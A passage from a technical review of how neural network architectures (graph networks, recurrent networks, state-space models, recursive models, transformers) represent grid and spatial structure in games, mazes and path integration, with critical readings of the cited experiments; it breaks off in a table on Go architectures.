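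Chess needs a different graph because a move has both a starting square and a landing square. *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2024) presents AlphaGateau, in which the squares are nodes and the possible moves are edges. An 8-by-8 board has 1,858 edges, and a 5-by-5 board has 455. Each edge has features for how many squares left and up the move goes, which pieces could make it, and whether it is legal in the current position. The input therefore includes both the connections between squares and their relative positions on the board.

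After training only on 5-by-5 chess, a ten-layer version had an Elo rating of 807 on the full board. After 100 more rounds of training on 8-by-8 chess, it reached 1,876, which was not clearly better than a five-layer version trained from scratch for a similar number of rounds. After 500 rounds, the five-layer version reached 2,105, compared with 667 for a small convolutional AlphaZero. But the convolutional network didn't receive the legal moves as input features, and Rigaux and Kashima trained each network only once, so the gap can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

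Some convolutional networks can also handle boards of different sizes. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) lists the same parameter count, 222,464, for its network on hexagonal boards from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8. The fully connected output layer is the obstacle in standard AlphaZero, as it was for the Sokoban agent on large levels.

### Hex without a board

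In Hex, two players take turns colouring tiles, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Keller, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *From Images to Connections*, trained a graph network on an input that replaces the board with a graph. In the red player's version, each empty tile and each red border is a node, with edges between neighbours. When either player takes a tile, its node disappears, and only if red took it do the node's neighbours become directly connected to each other.

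The graph keeps only the information that affects the game's result. Keller and colleagues show a 7-by-7 position and an 11-by-11 position that look very different but produce the same graph. No network could recover the tiles' coordinates from that graph, because it fits more than one board. The graph only describes relations between tiles, so any coordinates the network computed would be a layout it produced itself.

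They trained this network and two convolutional networks on 11-by-11 boards, then built 72 problems on boards from 8 by 8 to 25 by 25. In each problem, the right move at one end of the board depends on a tile at the other. The graph network made one mistake, compared with 31 and 36 for the convolutional networks. In the graph, a chain of red tiles becomes direct links between the empty tiles around it, so tiles that are far apart on the board can be close in the graph. One of the convolutional networks has 20 layers of 3-by-3 kernels, enough to carry information across an 11-by-11 board, but it got two of the four problems of that size wrong.

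In whole games, however, the same convolutional network beat the graph network on most board sizes from 8 by 8 to 15 by 15, but it did less well on the largest. Keller and colleagues think local patterns matter more in Hex than they had expected. Removing the coloured border tiles made the convolutional network much weaker, so it depended on border information, which the graph includes as nodes.

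### The map in a maze network

Manir and Oates (2025), in *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation*, tested whether the node vectors form a map, which none of these game studies did. They trained a graph convolutional network to label every cell of an open 10-by-10 grid as on or off the shortest path between two opposite corners. This type of network takes a weighted average over each node and its neighbours. A second network then adjusted the first network's weights for mazes in which some edges were missing, which raised accuracy from 61% to 93.6%.

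Manir and Oates compared the distances between the first layer's node vectors with the distances between the cells. The Pearson correlation was 0.904 and the rank correlation 0.909. They conclude that the network had formed an internal map "without explicit supervision on coordinates".

The coordinates were not training targets, but they were in the input. Each node's five features are its x and y coordinates, the number of blocked edges, and its number of edges before and after blocking. On the open grid, almost all the differences between cells come from x and y, and averaging barely changes these. On a 3-by-3 grid, a plain average over each cell and its neighbours turns the column numbers into:

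```
before         after
1  2  3        1.33  2  2.67
1  2  3        1.25  2  2.75
1  2  3        1.33  2  2.67
```

On the 10-by-10 grid, every cell away from the border keeps its exact coordinates. The learned weights can stretch or distort the result, but random weights would also tend to give nearby cells similar vectors. The x and y features alone reproduce straight-line distances perfectly, so a correlation of 0.90 means the layer preserved most of the map already in its input. Manir and Oates don't report results for an untrained copy of the network, which would show how much training contributed.

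Their noise experiment supports this reading. When they replaced the node features with random numbers but kept the connections, the correlation fell to between −0.06 and −0.02 in three mazes. They interpret this as the collapse of a map that the network needs. A simpler explanation is that the map came from the coordinates. One step of averaging can't create a map of the whole grid from noise, because the averages for cells more than two steps apart have no values in common. More layers would spread the similarity further, as repeated averaging did for the words on a grid in the previous section. A deeper network would therefore need an untrained control even without coordinates.

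The noise experiment isn't a full coordinate-free control either, since the network may lack a map simply because it can't do the task. Its accuracy fell to about 76%, no better than labelling nearly every cell "off", given that the path covers at least 19 of the 100 cells.

A successful control would also need different training mazes. An open grid with its start and goal in opposite corners is symmetric about the diagonal between them, so without coordinates the network would always give the two cells next to the start the same vector, even though every shortest path uses only one of them. Walls that break the symmetry would make the task possible and separate straight-line distance from path length.

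Another experiment trained a network on 8-by-8 mazes and tested it on larger ones. The correlation was 0.946 at 10 by 10 and 0.962 at 14 by 14. But the vectors were trained to preserve distances on the grid, and the inputs again included coordinates. The result shows that this mapping works on larger grids, but it doesn't show that the mapping develops without that training.

### Distances learned from path algorithms

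Direct evidence about what graph networks encode on grids is therefore thin. Researchers have studied their internals more closely on shortest-path problems in general graphs, where there is usually no plane to encode. The usual target is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which gives each node an estimate d of its distance from a source and repeatedly applies:

```
d(v)  ←  min( d(v),  min( d(u) + w(u,v) ) )      (inner minimum over the neighbours u of v)
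```

Here w(u,v) is the length of the edge. In the nine-cell maze with a wall at E, let the source be D, give it the value 0, and start the other cells at a very large number. With edges of length 1, four steps produce:

```
1  2  3
0  #  4
1  2  3
```

This is a relational code that accounts for the wall, since F is four steps from D. It is also stored square by square, with one number in each node. But A and G have the same value, so these numbers alone don't determine where a square lies.

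In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) found this rule in a two-layer graph network in which each node takes the minimum over its neighbours' messages. They scored each connection between units by estimating how much the output would change if the connection's activation came from a corrupted input, then built a circuit from the highest-scoring paths. From 18,240 connections, they recovered the ten-parameter circuit that earlier theory had predicted. Ranking connections by weight size also recovered it, because training had penalised unnecessary weights. The network was trained on graphs of up to six nodes and tested on graphs of up to 200.

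The design made this solution likely, since taking a minimum is part of the algorithm. Training still had to find the additions and discard the other weights. When He and colleagues trained a network to find both shortest distances and the nodes reachable from the source, it used its distance estimates to determine which nodes were reachable instead of learning a separate search.

Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, studied a larger network with 128 numbers per node, also trained on Bellman-Ford. Three directions explained 96.4% of the variation in its activations across the algorithm's steps. Graphs with different edge lengths formed clusters if the algorithm made the same choices on them. Removing the main direction of the nearest cluster lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 63.5%, so the network depends on this structure.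 But before the analysis, they reduced each graph to a single vector by taking the maximum over its nodes. The clusters therefore describe how the algorithm proceeds on a whole graph and can't show how the vectors of individual nodes are arranged.

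## Recurrent networks without a built-in grid

A graph network keeps a separate vector for each node. A plain recurrent network has only one vector, its hidden state, and updates it like this:

```
h(t+1) = g( W·h(t) + U·a(t) + b )
```

Here a(t) is the input at step t, such as the agent's latest movement. W, U and b are learned, and g is a fixed function that acts on each unit separately. W lets every unit affect every other. As in a fully connected network, the order of the units is arbitrary, so the design doesn't assign units to squares. The same is true of an ordinary LSTM.

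The network must therefore encode any map either as a pattern in activation space, such as two directions that hold coordinates, or in the *tuning* of single units, meaning how active each unit is at each location. Researchers display tuning as a *rate map*, a picture of the arena coloured by the unit's average activity at each point. A recurrent unit has only one value at a time, so researchers assemble its rate map from many moments of a long walk. A channel of a convolutional network can look similar, but it holds a value for every position at once.

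### Adding up movements

*Path integration* means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. Take a network with three units in which W leaves h unchanged and g does nothing. A step right adds (2, 1, 2), a step up adds (−2, 2, 1), and steps left and down subtract the same vectors:

```
start     0 0 0
right     2 1 2
right     4 2 4
up        2 4 5
left      0 3 3
```

The dot product of the last vector with (2, 1, 2), divided by 9, is 1, which means the agent is one square right of the start. The dot product with (−2, 2, 1), divided by 9, is also 1, which means the agent is one square up. No single unit stands for either coordinate or for any square.

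This design favours a coordinate code because the term U·a(t) is the same wherever the agent is, so a step right has to change h by the same vector everywhere, at least before g acts. If the network used an unrelated vector for each square, it would need to combine the current square with the movement to find the next vector, which takes extra units and many more learned weights.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes a way to encode many positions with few units while keeping the update simple. In a corridor of 12 squares numbered from 0, one group of three units can hold the remainder after dividing the position by 3, and another group of four can hold the remainder after dividing by 4. Square 7 has the remainders 1 and 3. A step right adds 1 to each remainder, wrapping to 0 when it reaches the divisor, which gives 2 and 0, the remainders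 of square 8. This code uses seven units instead of the 12 needed with one unit per square, and the rule for a step is the same in every square.

A linear probe for the square's number would fail on this code. When the second remainder changes from 0 to 1, the position goes from 0 to 9 if the first remainder is 0, but from 4 to 1 if the first remainder is 1. No weighted sum can produce both changes, so a failed linear probe doesn't rule out a precise code for position.

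### Units with a lattice of active spots

Neuroscientists are interested in codes that repeat across space because of *grid cells*, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice across the floor.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to track a simulated animal's position in an arena. At each of 500 steps, the network received the animal's speed and direction. Two outputs, each a weighted sum of the units' activity, had to match the animal's x and y coordinates. Some units became active at spots that formed a regular lattice across the arena, and others were active along a wall or in parallel bands. The lattices were rectangular in square arenas and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones.

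Here the training target already required a coordinate code, because the two outputs are in effect linear probes trained together with the network. But the target didn't specify how single units should behave. Cueva and Wei saw lattices only when they added noise, set the speed to zero much of the time and penalised high activity.

The walls also helped the network correct accumulated errors. The network could detect a wall only from the simulated animal's changes in direction to stay inside, but it used these changes to correct its errors, and its accuracy stayed stable on walks at least 10,000 times longer than those in training. The boundary serves as a landmark, much as zero padding does in a convolutional network.

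In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained an LSTM in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Its outputs had to imitate *place cells*, which are each active near one location, and cells that track head direction. A layer of 512 units sat between the LSTM and the outputs, and dropout silenced a random half of these units at each step. After 15 seconds of walking, the network's average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained copy.

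Of the 512 units, 129 had significantly hexagonal rate maps, and the share averaged 23% over 100 repeats of the training. No such units developed without dropout or a similar constraint. The hexagonal units were in a layer with no recurrent connections of its own.

Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that had to find a hidden goal. The agent stored the layer's activations when it reached the goal and used them to return. When the researchers replaced the stored pattern with one from another location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, although the goal was not there. The agent evidently uses the pattern to identify its destination, but any code that distinguishes locations could do the same.

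### Where the lattice comes from

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher for hexagonal structure than smoothed random noise. The network also stopped tracking position beyond the training arena. When a wall was removed and the simulated animal walked past where it had stood, the units' activity usually froze at the values it had reached at the boundary.

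A simpler recurrent network avoided both problems. Penalising large weights let it keep tracking position outside the arena, and forbidding negative activity produced clear hexagons. Tracking outside the arena is better evidence for a coordinate code than a rate map is, because a network that had only memorised familiar places would fail there.

Sorscher and colleagues trained this network, the LSTM design, and a one-layer feedforward network on place-cell patterns. The feedforward network received place-cell activity directly and did no path integration, yet all three developed the same kinds of rate map.

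| Place-cell pattern and constraint | Rate maps in all three networks |
|---|---|
| Broad bump of activity around one point | Square lattice |
| Bump with a negative ring around it | Irregular, roughly repeating |
| Bump with a negative ring, and no negative activity or weights in the trained network | Hexagonal lattice |

Their explanation is that all three networks have to relate hidden units to place cells through one layer of weights, using little activity. The most efficient hidden units are waves across the arena, which are eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities between positions, much as the Laplacian eigenvectors were on a maze grid. The shape of the bump determines which waves are strongest. If the bump has width s and the negative ring comes from subtracting a wider bump of width r with the same total, the strength of a wave with frequency k is:

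```
strength(k) = exp( -s²k²/2 ) - exp( -r²k²/2 )
```

With s = 1 and r = 2, this gives:

```
k                 0      0.5    1      2
bump alone        1.00   0.88   0.61   0.14
bump with ring    0      0.28   0.47   0.14
```

With the plain bump, the peak is at the broadest waves, and the ring shifts it to waves near k = 1. Three such waves with directions 120 degrees apart can add up to a hexagonal lattice. Doubling both widths halves the peak frequency and so doubles the lattice spacing.

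### The dispute over training targets

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, challenged the idea that path integration produces grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, including plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, with different targets and settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network counted if just one unit scored high enough. No grid-like units appeared when the targets were x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or plain bumps.

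Lattices formed only when the bump had a negative ring. Earlier papers described making this ring by subtracting one bump from another of equal height, but their code gave the two bumps equal totals. With equal heights in two dimensions, a bump twice as wide has four times the total, and the strongest wave is the one with k = 0, which has no spacing. The bump's width also set the lattice's spacing, and nearly all networks developed only one spacing, whereas an animal has several.

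Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that these results agree with their theory, because hexagonal lattices appear exactly when the theory predicts them. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory is about training targets, not path integration, since networks without any velocity input also form lattices.

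They also found cases where the theory seems to fail. They subtracted one Gaussian bump from another, using values for which the theory predicts lattices. Only one ratio of heights worked as well as the equal-total version, and only in one of three runs. Code released by Sorscher's group did produce square lattices with plain bumps, but it used a more complex LSTM with heavy dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared, though the network still tracked position well.

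Both groups accept that recurrent networks learn to track position and that the targets strongly affect whether lattices appear. They disagree mainly about how reliable the theory is and whether it explains grid cells in the brain. A network can also develop a lattice without recurrence, which matters more for a claim about architecture than this dispute does. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a convolutional network that has no memory and finds its way by sight.

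Path integration may still affect how the lattices line up. Dorrell and Whittington point out that models trained only to encode position tend to produce two groups of lattices, rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the groups, so that one update rule can work for every unit with the same spacing. But they also describe work on standard recurrent networks in which band-like units track position, and the network can do so without its grid-like units. The bands follow movement along two separate directions, so they are closer to the two coordinates in the three-unit example than to a hexagonal lattice.

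Some later models build in more of the geometry. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity input so that small steps of equal length move the hidden vector equally far, whatever their direction. This rescaling was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network, but with it the researchers built the plane's local distances into the model.

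*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports a model that forms both grid-like and place-like units. The paper finds that merely connecting a network that forms one type to a network that forms the other doesn't produce both. The model also reproduces the way these patterns break into fragments in a hairpin maze. A code that only summed movements would give the same pattern with or without the maze's walls, so the tuning in this model probably also reflects which places are connected.

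### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In these experiments, the researchers specified how the network should report its position. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, instead rewarded agents only for approaching and reaching a goal. The agents moved through digital copies of real houses without sight, touch or hearing. Each had a three-layer LSTM whose memory held 3,072 numbers in no spatial arrangement.

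The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in unfamiliar houses. Without memory they almost always failed, and performance improved with memory length up to about 1,000 steps. But they didn't have to path-integrate, because the LSTM received their current position and heading relative to the start at every step. They had to remember where they had been and where they had bumped into things. A linear probe of the memory was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision, and 96% accurate using only ten of the 3,072 units.

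To test what else the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent at the original starting point. They measured success weighted by how close the path came to the shortest possible one. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%, but part of this 22-point gain comes from leaving out trials that the first agent failed. Second agents that began with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained LSTM, scored about 13 points lower than those given the first agent's memory, which is a fairer measure of that memory's value. The memory helped just as much on the return trip from the goal to the start.

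They also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true plans averaged 32.5% of the area covered by either, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained LSTM. Training therefore added information about the layout of the house.

The floor plan is weaker evidence of a map-like code. The decoder converts the memory into a 6-by-6 grid, then enlarges it to 96 by 96 with convolutional layers that also receive coordinates. The decoder therefore supplies the picture format, and it also adds features typical of houses. For example, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel one to make a corridor. The decoder might be able to draw such a plan from a memory of just the path and the collisions.

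Other decoders could recover the agent's earlier positions, up to 256 steps back, but they were less accurate for detours that looped back on themselves. Of 216 sampled trials, 62% included at least one such detour, and the detours averaged 101 steps. Much of the second agent's advantage came from skipping them. Skipping detours fits a remembered route with the loops removed as well as it fits a coordinate map, although the second agent also took some shortcuts through places the first had not visited.

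The same analysis found no conclusive evidence of a floor plan in the memory of agents with a depth camera. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows easier solutions. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest paths but failed completely in new houses. Whether an LSTM learns something useful about the layout of its surroundings therefore depends on the input and the task.

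### State-space models

*State-space models*, such as Mamba, are recurrent networks with a linear state update, which lets them process whole sequences in parallel during training. In Mamba, the matrix that updates the state depends on the current input, so *MapFormer* (2025) interprets Mamba as a path integrator in which each action has its own matrix.

For this to work, the matrices have to combine the way movements do. Suppose a pair of numbers encodes a column as an angle. A step right turns the pair by 30 degrees and a step left turns it back, so two steps right and one left turn it by 30 degrees in total. Turning requires a 2-by-2 block of weights that mixes the two numbers. A diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 can only shrink each number separately, so a later step can't undo an earlier one.

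*MapFormer* identifies a limitation of this kind in Mamba and its successor Mamba2, and proposes MAmPa, a version with block-diagonal matrices. The limitation applies to storing position by transforming the state. A diagonal model could still add movements to its state, as the three-unit network did, but any decay would gradually erase older movements. If each step kept 99% of the state, only 37% of a movement's contribution would remain after 100 steps. This argument shows which codes the design can support, but only tests on trained models can show which of those codes the models learn in a grid world.

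### Memory in the shape of a grid

The Sokoban agents in an earlier section are also recurrent, but their memory has a site for every square, so Bush and colleagues could read a plan one site at a time. That would make no sense in the blind agents' LSTM, which has no such sites. How a recurrent network's memory is laid out determines whether a remembered fact has an obvious location.

Even so, a network with a grid-shaped memory doesn't have to store every fact about a location in the matching cell. *Grid or Nodes?* (2026) tested FloWM, a network that predicts a scene containing coloured blocks, some of them out of view. A linear probe with 1,282 parameters was used to detect each block from the features of one memory cell at a time. A convolutional probe with 7.06 million parameters, more than half as many as FloWM has, could use the whole grid.

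The two probes agreed on blocks in view. For blocks out of view, the single-cell probe found 66% and the convolutional probe 89%. Finding the additional blocks required information from neighbouring cells or a non-linear combination of features, so the convolutional probe was computing part of the answer. FloWM rewrites the cells in view from its own predicted images, which may help to keep those blocks in the right cells, but once a block is out of view, its position depends on what the network has learned to preserve.

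## Experiments that change the architecture and keep the task

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of one network at a time, and these studies differ in more than architecture. For example, the Sokoban agents and Othello-GPT also differ in input, training objective and the probes researchers used on them.

If the two encode their boards differently, architecture is only one possible cause. The training objective alone can cause a difference, since exploratory and goal-directed training gave two networks of the same GPT-2 design different codes for the same grid. The probe matters too, because a one-site probe can only find information stored site by site.

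### Requirements for a matched comparison

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to give every network the same information in the same form, train it on the same examples and objective, and measure it the same way. They also need to train each design several times to tell differences between designs from differences between runs. If they probe the activations, they need an untrained copy of each network as a baseline.

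Some of these conditions conflict, such as matching parameter count and matching speed. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built six-block networks for 9-by-9 Go. The all-convolutional one has 7.1 million parameters and takes 3.1 milliseconds to evaluate a position. The all-transformer one has 3.4 million parameters and takes 8.1 milliseconds. Adding blocks to the transformer would bring its parameter count closer to the convolutional network's but make it even slower. In such cases, researchers have to choose what to match or test each design at several sizes.

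The comparison also has to vary the property being studied. Bush and colleagues, for example, compared a recurrent Sokoban agent with a ResNet. This tested the effect of recurrence but not of the grid, because both networks had one.

### Attention against fixed mixing

The cleanest swaps of one component come from small recursive models, which solve a puzzle by applying the same small network many times. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only two layers. For each square it keeps a vector y for the current answer and a vector z for intermediate work. With x for the puzzle, one round is:

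```
z  ←  net( x + y + z )      (six times)
y  ←  net( y + z )          (once)
```

The model does three such rounds per step and takes up to 16 steps. In one version, the squares exchange information through attention. In the other, a small fully connected network mixes the squares. Leaving out its hidden layer, the mixing is:

```
new(i) = Σ M(i,j) · old(j)      (sum over all squares j)
```

The table M is fixed after training, whereas attention computes its weights from the contents of the squares in each puzzle. M also has a separate entry for every pair of squares, so this step doesn't share weights across the board. The swap changes how information passes between squares, but both versions keep a vector for each square, so an image-like layout is available in both.

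Wang and Reid (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid*, added two versions in which Mamba-2, a state-space model, does part of the mixing. Mamba-2 reads the squares in a fixed order and passes information only forwards, so they combined it with attention or with fixed mixing. The table shows the percentage of 9-by-9 Sudokus and 30-by-30 mazes that each version solved exactly.

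| How squares exchange information | Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau | Mazes, Jolicoeur-Martineau | Sudoku, Wang and Reid | Mazes, Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 74.7 | 85.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| Fixed mixing | 87.4 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 and attention | | | 66.5 | 80.6 |
| Mamba-2 and fixed mixing | | | 84.2 | 0.0 |

One explanation is that each Sudoku cell always conflicts with the same 20 others, in its row, column and box, so a fixed table can store those links. In a maze, the connections between squares depend on where the walls are. But fixed links don't rule out solving mazes. The convolutional Sokoban agents also have fixed kernels, and they stop a path at a wall by changing the activations there.

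The number of weights and the amount of data are probably just as important. A table for 81 squares has 6,561 entries, and one for 900 squares has 810,000. The fixed-mixing model has 5 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for mazes, while the attention model has about 7 million for both. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on 1,000 puzzles of each type, but used 1,000 altered copies of each Sudoku and only eight orientations of each maze. Without weight sharing, the fixed-mixing model also has to learn the same link separately for each square.

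Results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30, also suggest that grid size alone isn't the problem. Fixed mixing reached 29.6%, compared with 44.6% for attention, and the training data included about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the poor results on large grids to inductive bias and excess capacity, but didn't test the two separately.

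The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Wang and Reid's attention model and Mamba-2 hybrid were nearly the same size, at 6.83 and 6.86 million parameters, but maze accuracy ranged from 6% to 85% across saved checkpoints. The attention model's maze score also differs by almost 25 points between the two studies, which is more than the 20-point gap Wang and Reid found between attention and the hybrid. On Sudoku, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that the fixed-mixing model's accuracy collapses late in training. The final weights score 11 points below the best checkpoint, a drop nearly as large as the Sudoku gap between fixed mixing and attention.

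The gap between the two types also depends on how many steps the models run. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran trained models of both types on the same 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of 16. The share of puzzles solved at some point rose from 59.2% to 87.5% with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% with fixed mixing. The gap shrank from 15 points to four, so much of fixed mixing's advantage at 16 steps came from solving puzzles in fewer steps. They also found that some maze answers marked wrong were valid paths that differed from the reference path.

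Krishna and colleagues also measured activations and found that, in both models, the vectors changed much less from step to step once the puzzle was solved. They then nudged the solved state in the direction that the next step would amplify most. The nudge faded within 16 steps in the attention model but lasted longer in the fixed-mixing model, so networks that solve the same puzzles can respond differently to the same kind of disturbance. But these measurements combine all the squares' vectors into one long vector, so they don't show which square's vector holds which fact.

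### A two-dimensional memory for mazes

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, changed the layout of the networks' memory. The networks receive a map of a small maze and a series of moves, and must give the agent's final position without seeing any intermediate positions. Some mazes contain keys, and others have rivers that carry the agent along. The validation mazes do not appear in the training data, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right.

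The first model is a plain transformer that reads the map and the moves as one string of characters, in which a map square and the one below it are a line apart. The second adds memory cells with no spatial arrangement. The third has a two-dimensional memory that starts as a copy of the map, with learned vectors for each character, row and column. After each move, the model writes information about it into this memory, and attention between the memory cells then updates the memory.

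The third model came in two forms. In one, the part that writes the answer can read both the text and the memory. In the other, it can read only the final state of the memory, so that state must contain all the information from the map and the moves that the answer requires. All the models had the same training examples.

| Task | Plain transformer | Unstructured memory | 2-D memory and text | 2-D memory only |
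|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 with keys, four moves | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| 4 by 4 with keys, two moves | 0.951 | 0.886 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 3 by 4 with rivers, two moves | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.905 | 0.973 |

Out of 1,000 validation examples for the 4-by-4 task, the plain transformer got 49 wrong, the model with unstructured memory got 114 wrong, and the best model got none wrong. Potapov concludes that a spatial arrangement helps where extra memory alone doesn't.

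The two forms of the third model complicate this conclusion. Both have a two-dimensional memory, but the form that could also read the text beat the plain transformer by about 2.5 points on the two harder tasks and did no better on the easiest. At least half of the improvement appeared only when the answer had to come through the memory. The model with the unstructured memory also had an ordinary text stream, so it could ignore the memory. A fairer control would require the answer to come through an unstructured memory.

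Potapov did not match the models' parameters. The two-dimensional memory also receives the map's geometry at the start, while the plain transformer has to infer rows and columns from positions in a string. The comparison therefore changes both the input format and the memory. Giving the plain transformer the same row and column vectors would separate their effects.

The amount of data had a larger effect than the memory. On the 4-by-4 task, the plain transformer scored 0.726 with 2,000 examples, 0.894 with 4,000, and 0.951 with 20,000 examples that included related tasks. These tasks have at most 16 cells and only two moves, but the model that read only its memory also did well on longer sequences. When predicting the text that described the result of each of eight moves, this model got every description right in 99.7% of sequences, compared with 86.9% for the plain transformer.

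Because that model had no other source, its final memory must contain the agent's position in some form. The position may not be stored in the matching cell, though, because attention connects all the memory cells and the part that writes the answer can read any of them. Potapov acknowledges this and suggests probing or editing the cells, but did neither. The location test that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent would suit this memory well.

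### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, compared five types of sequence model without reading their activations. They asked whether a trained network relies on the task state when it learns something new from a few examples. In their simplest task, an agent moves along a line of up to five positions, starting at position 1. With R for right, L for left and a dot for staying put:

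```
R R L      ends at 2
R . .      ends at 2
R R .      ends at 3
```

The network first learns to predict the next move in many such sequences. The researchers then give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples. If the network treats position as the relevant fact, its predictions for the first two sequences should agree whatever the labels are. Its predictions for the third sequence should agree with them only about half the time. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compute two scores:

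```
R-IB  =  share of same-state pairs with equal predictions
D-IB  =  1 - share of different-state pairs with equal predictions
```

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different predictions for inputs with different states. Both are necessary because a network that always predicts 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

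| Model | Line of five, R-IB | Line of five, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

On the line task, the transformer scored lowest, although all five models always predicted a legal next move. A recurrent network can update a position after each move, which may make position easier to reuse. However, the plain recurrent network and the LSTM had two layers in this task, the transformer had 12 and the Mamba models had 24, so the result could reflect how well networks of different depths learn from 100 examples. Comparing each model with an untrained copy partly controls for depth. Pretraining raised the transformer's R-IB by 0.215, the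 smallest gain of the five, and the transformer was the only model whose D-IB fell.

Vafa and colleagues write that all the models did worse on Othello than on the line. This is true of D-IB, but R-IB was higher on Othello for every model except the LSTM. Pretraining to predict Othello moves made all five models more likely than their untrained copies to treat different boards as the same. D-IB fell in every model, from 0.843 to 0.624 in the transformer, while the transformer's R-IB hardly changed.

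The researchers found a likely reason. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and all five models gave more similar predictions for such pairs than for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output whole boards, the boards it got wrong often allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. The Othello test covers only the first ten moves of a game, because the researchers needed many move orders that lead to the same board.

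These results are consistent with the accurate linear probes on Othello-GPT, because a network can encode the board and still rely on something else when it learns a new task. The inductive bias probe measures what it relies on then, and models with better scores also did better when retrained to predict facts such as which player has more discs.

The method reveals little about format, however. Each state gets its own random label, so the score depends on whether two states are identical, not on how close they are. Vafa and colleagues regard this as a strength, because equivalent encodings get the same score. But a perfect relational code and a perfect coordinate code should then both score well. A coordinate code might even be at a disadvantage, because labels that alternate along a line are harder to learn from a single coordinate than from a separate direction for each position. Labels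 that vary smoothly across a board, or along the paths of a maze, would test geometry better.

### Transformers and convolution in Go

Strong Go programs can misjudge whether a large ring of stones is safe, and an opponent trained to exploit this can beat programs that no human could beat in normal play. Researchers have tested whether convolution causes this failure. The developer of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging groups of stones, and that this rule fails on large groups.

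Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the idea by training a player with a 16-layer vision transformer in place of the convolutional network. The player learned by playing against itself, using a method similar to KataGo's. They estimated that, with enough search, it reached the level of top human professionals. It still lost 78% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit the same weakness.

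The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. The result doesn't rule out an effect of convolution, because the transformer player was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search, and the researchers did not compare it with a convolutional player of equal strength. They also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never need to judge these shapes correctly.

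Ju and colleagues had more success with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional (R) and transformer (T) blocks. They first trained different arrangements of six blocks on 9-by-9 Go, using one million self-play games for each, and tested them against KataGo models.

| Arrangement | Parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 7.1 million | 54.6% |
| TTTTTT | 3.4 million | 39.9% |
| TRRRRT | 6.0 million | 43.9% |
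| RTRRRT | 6.0 million | 54.4% |
| RRTRRT | 6.0 million | 60.8% |
| RRRTRT | 6.0 million | 49.1% |
| RRRRTT | 6.0 million | 51.8% |

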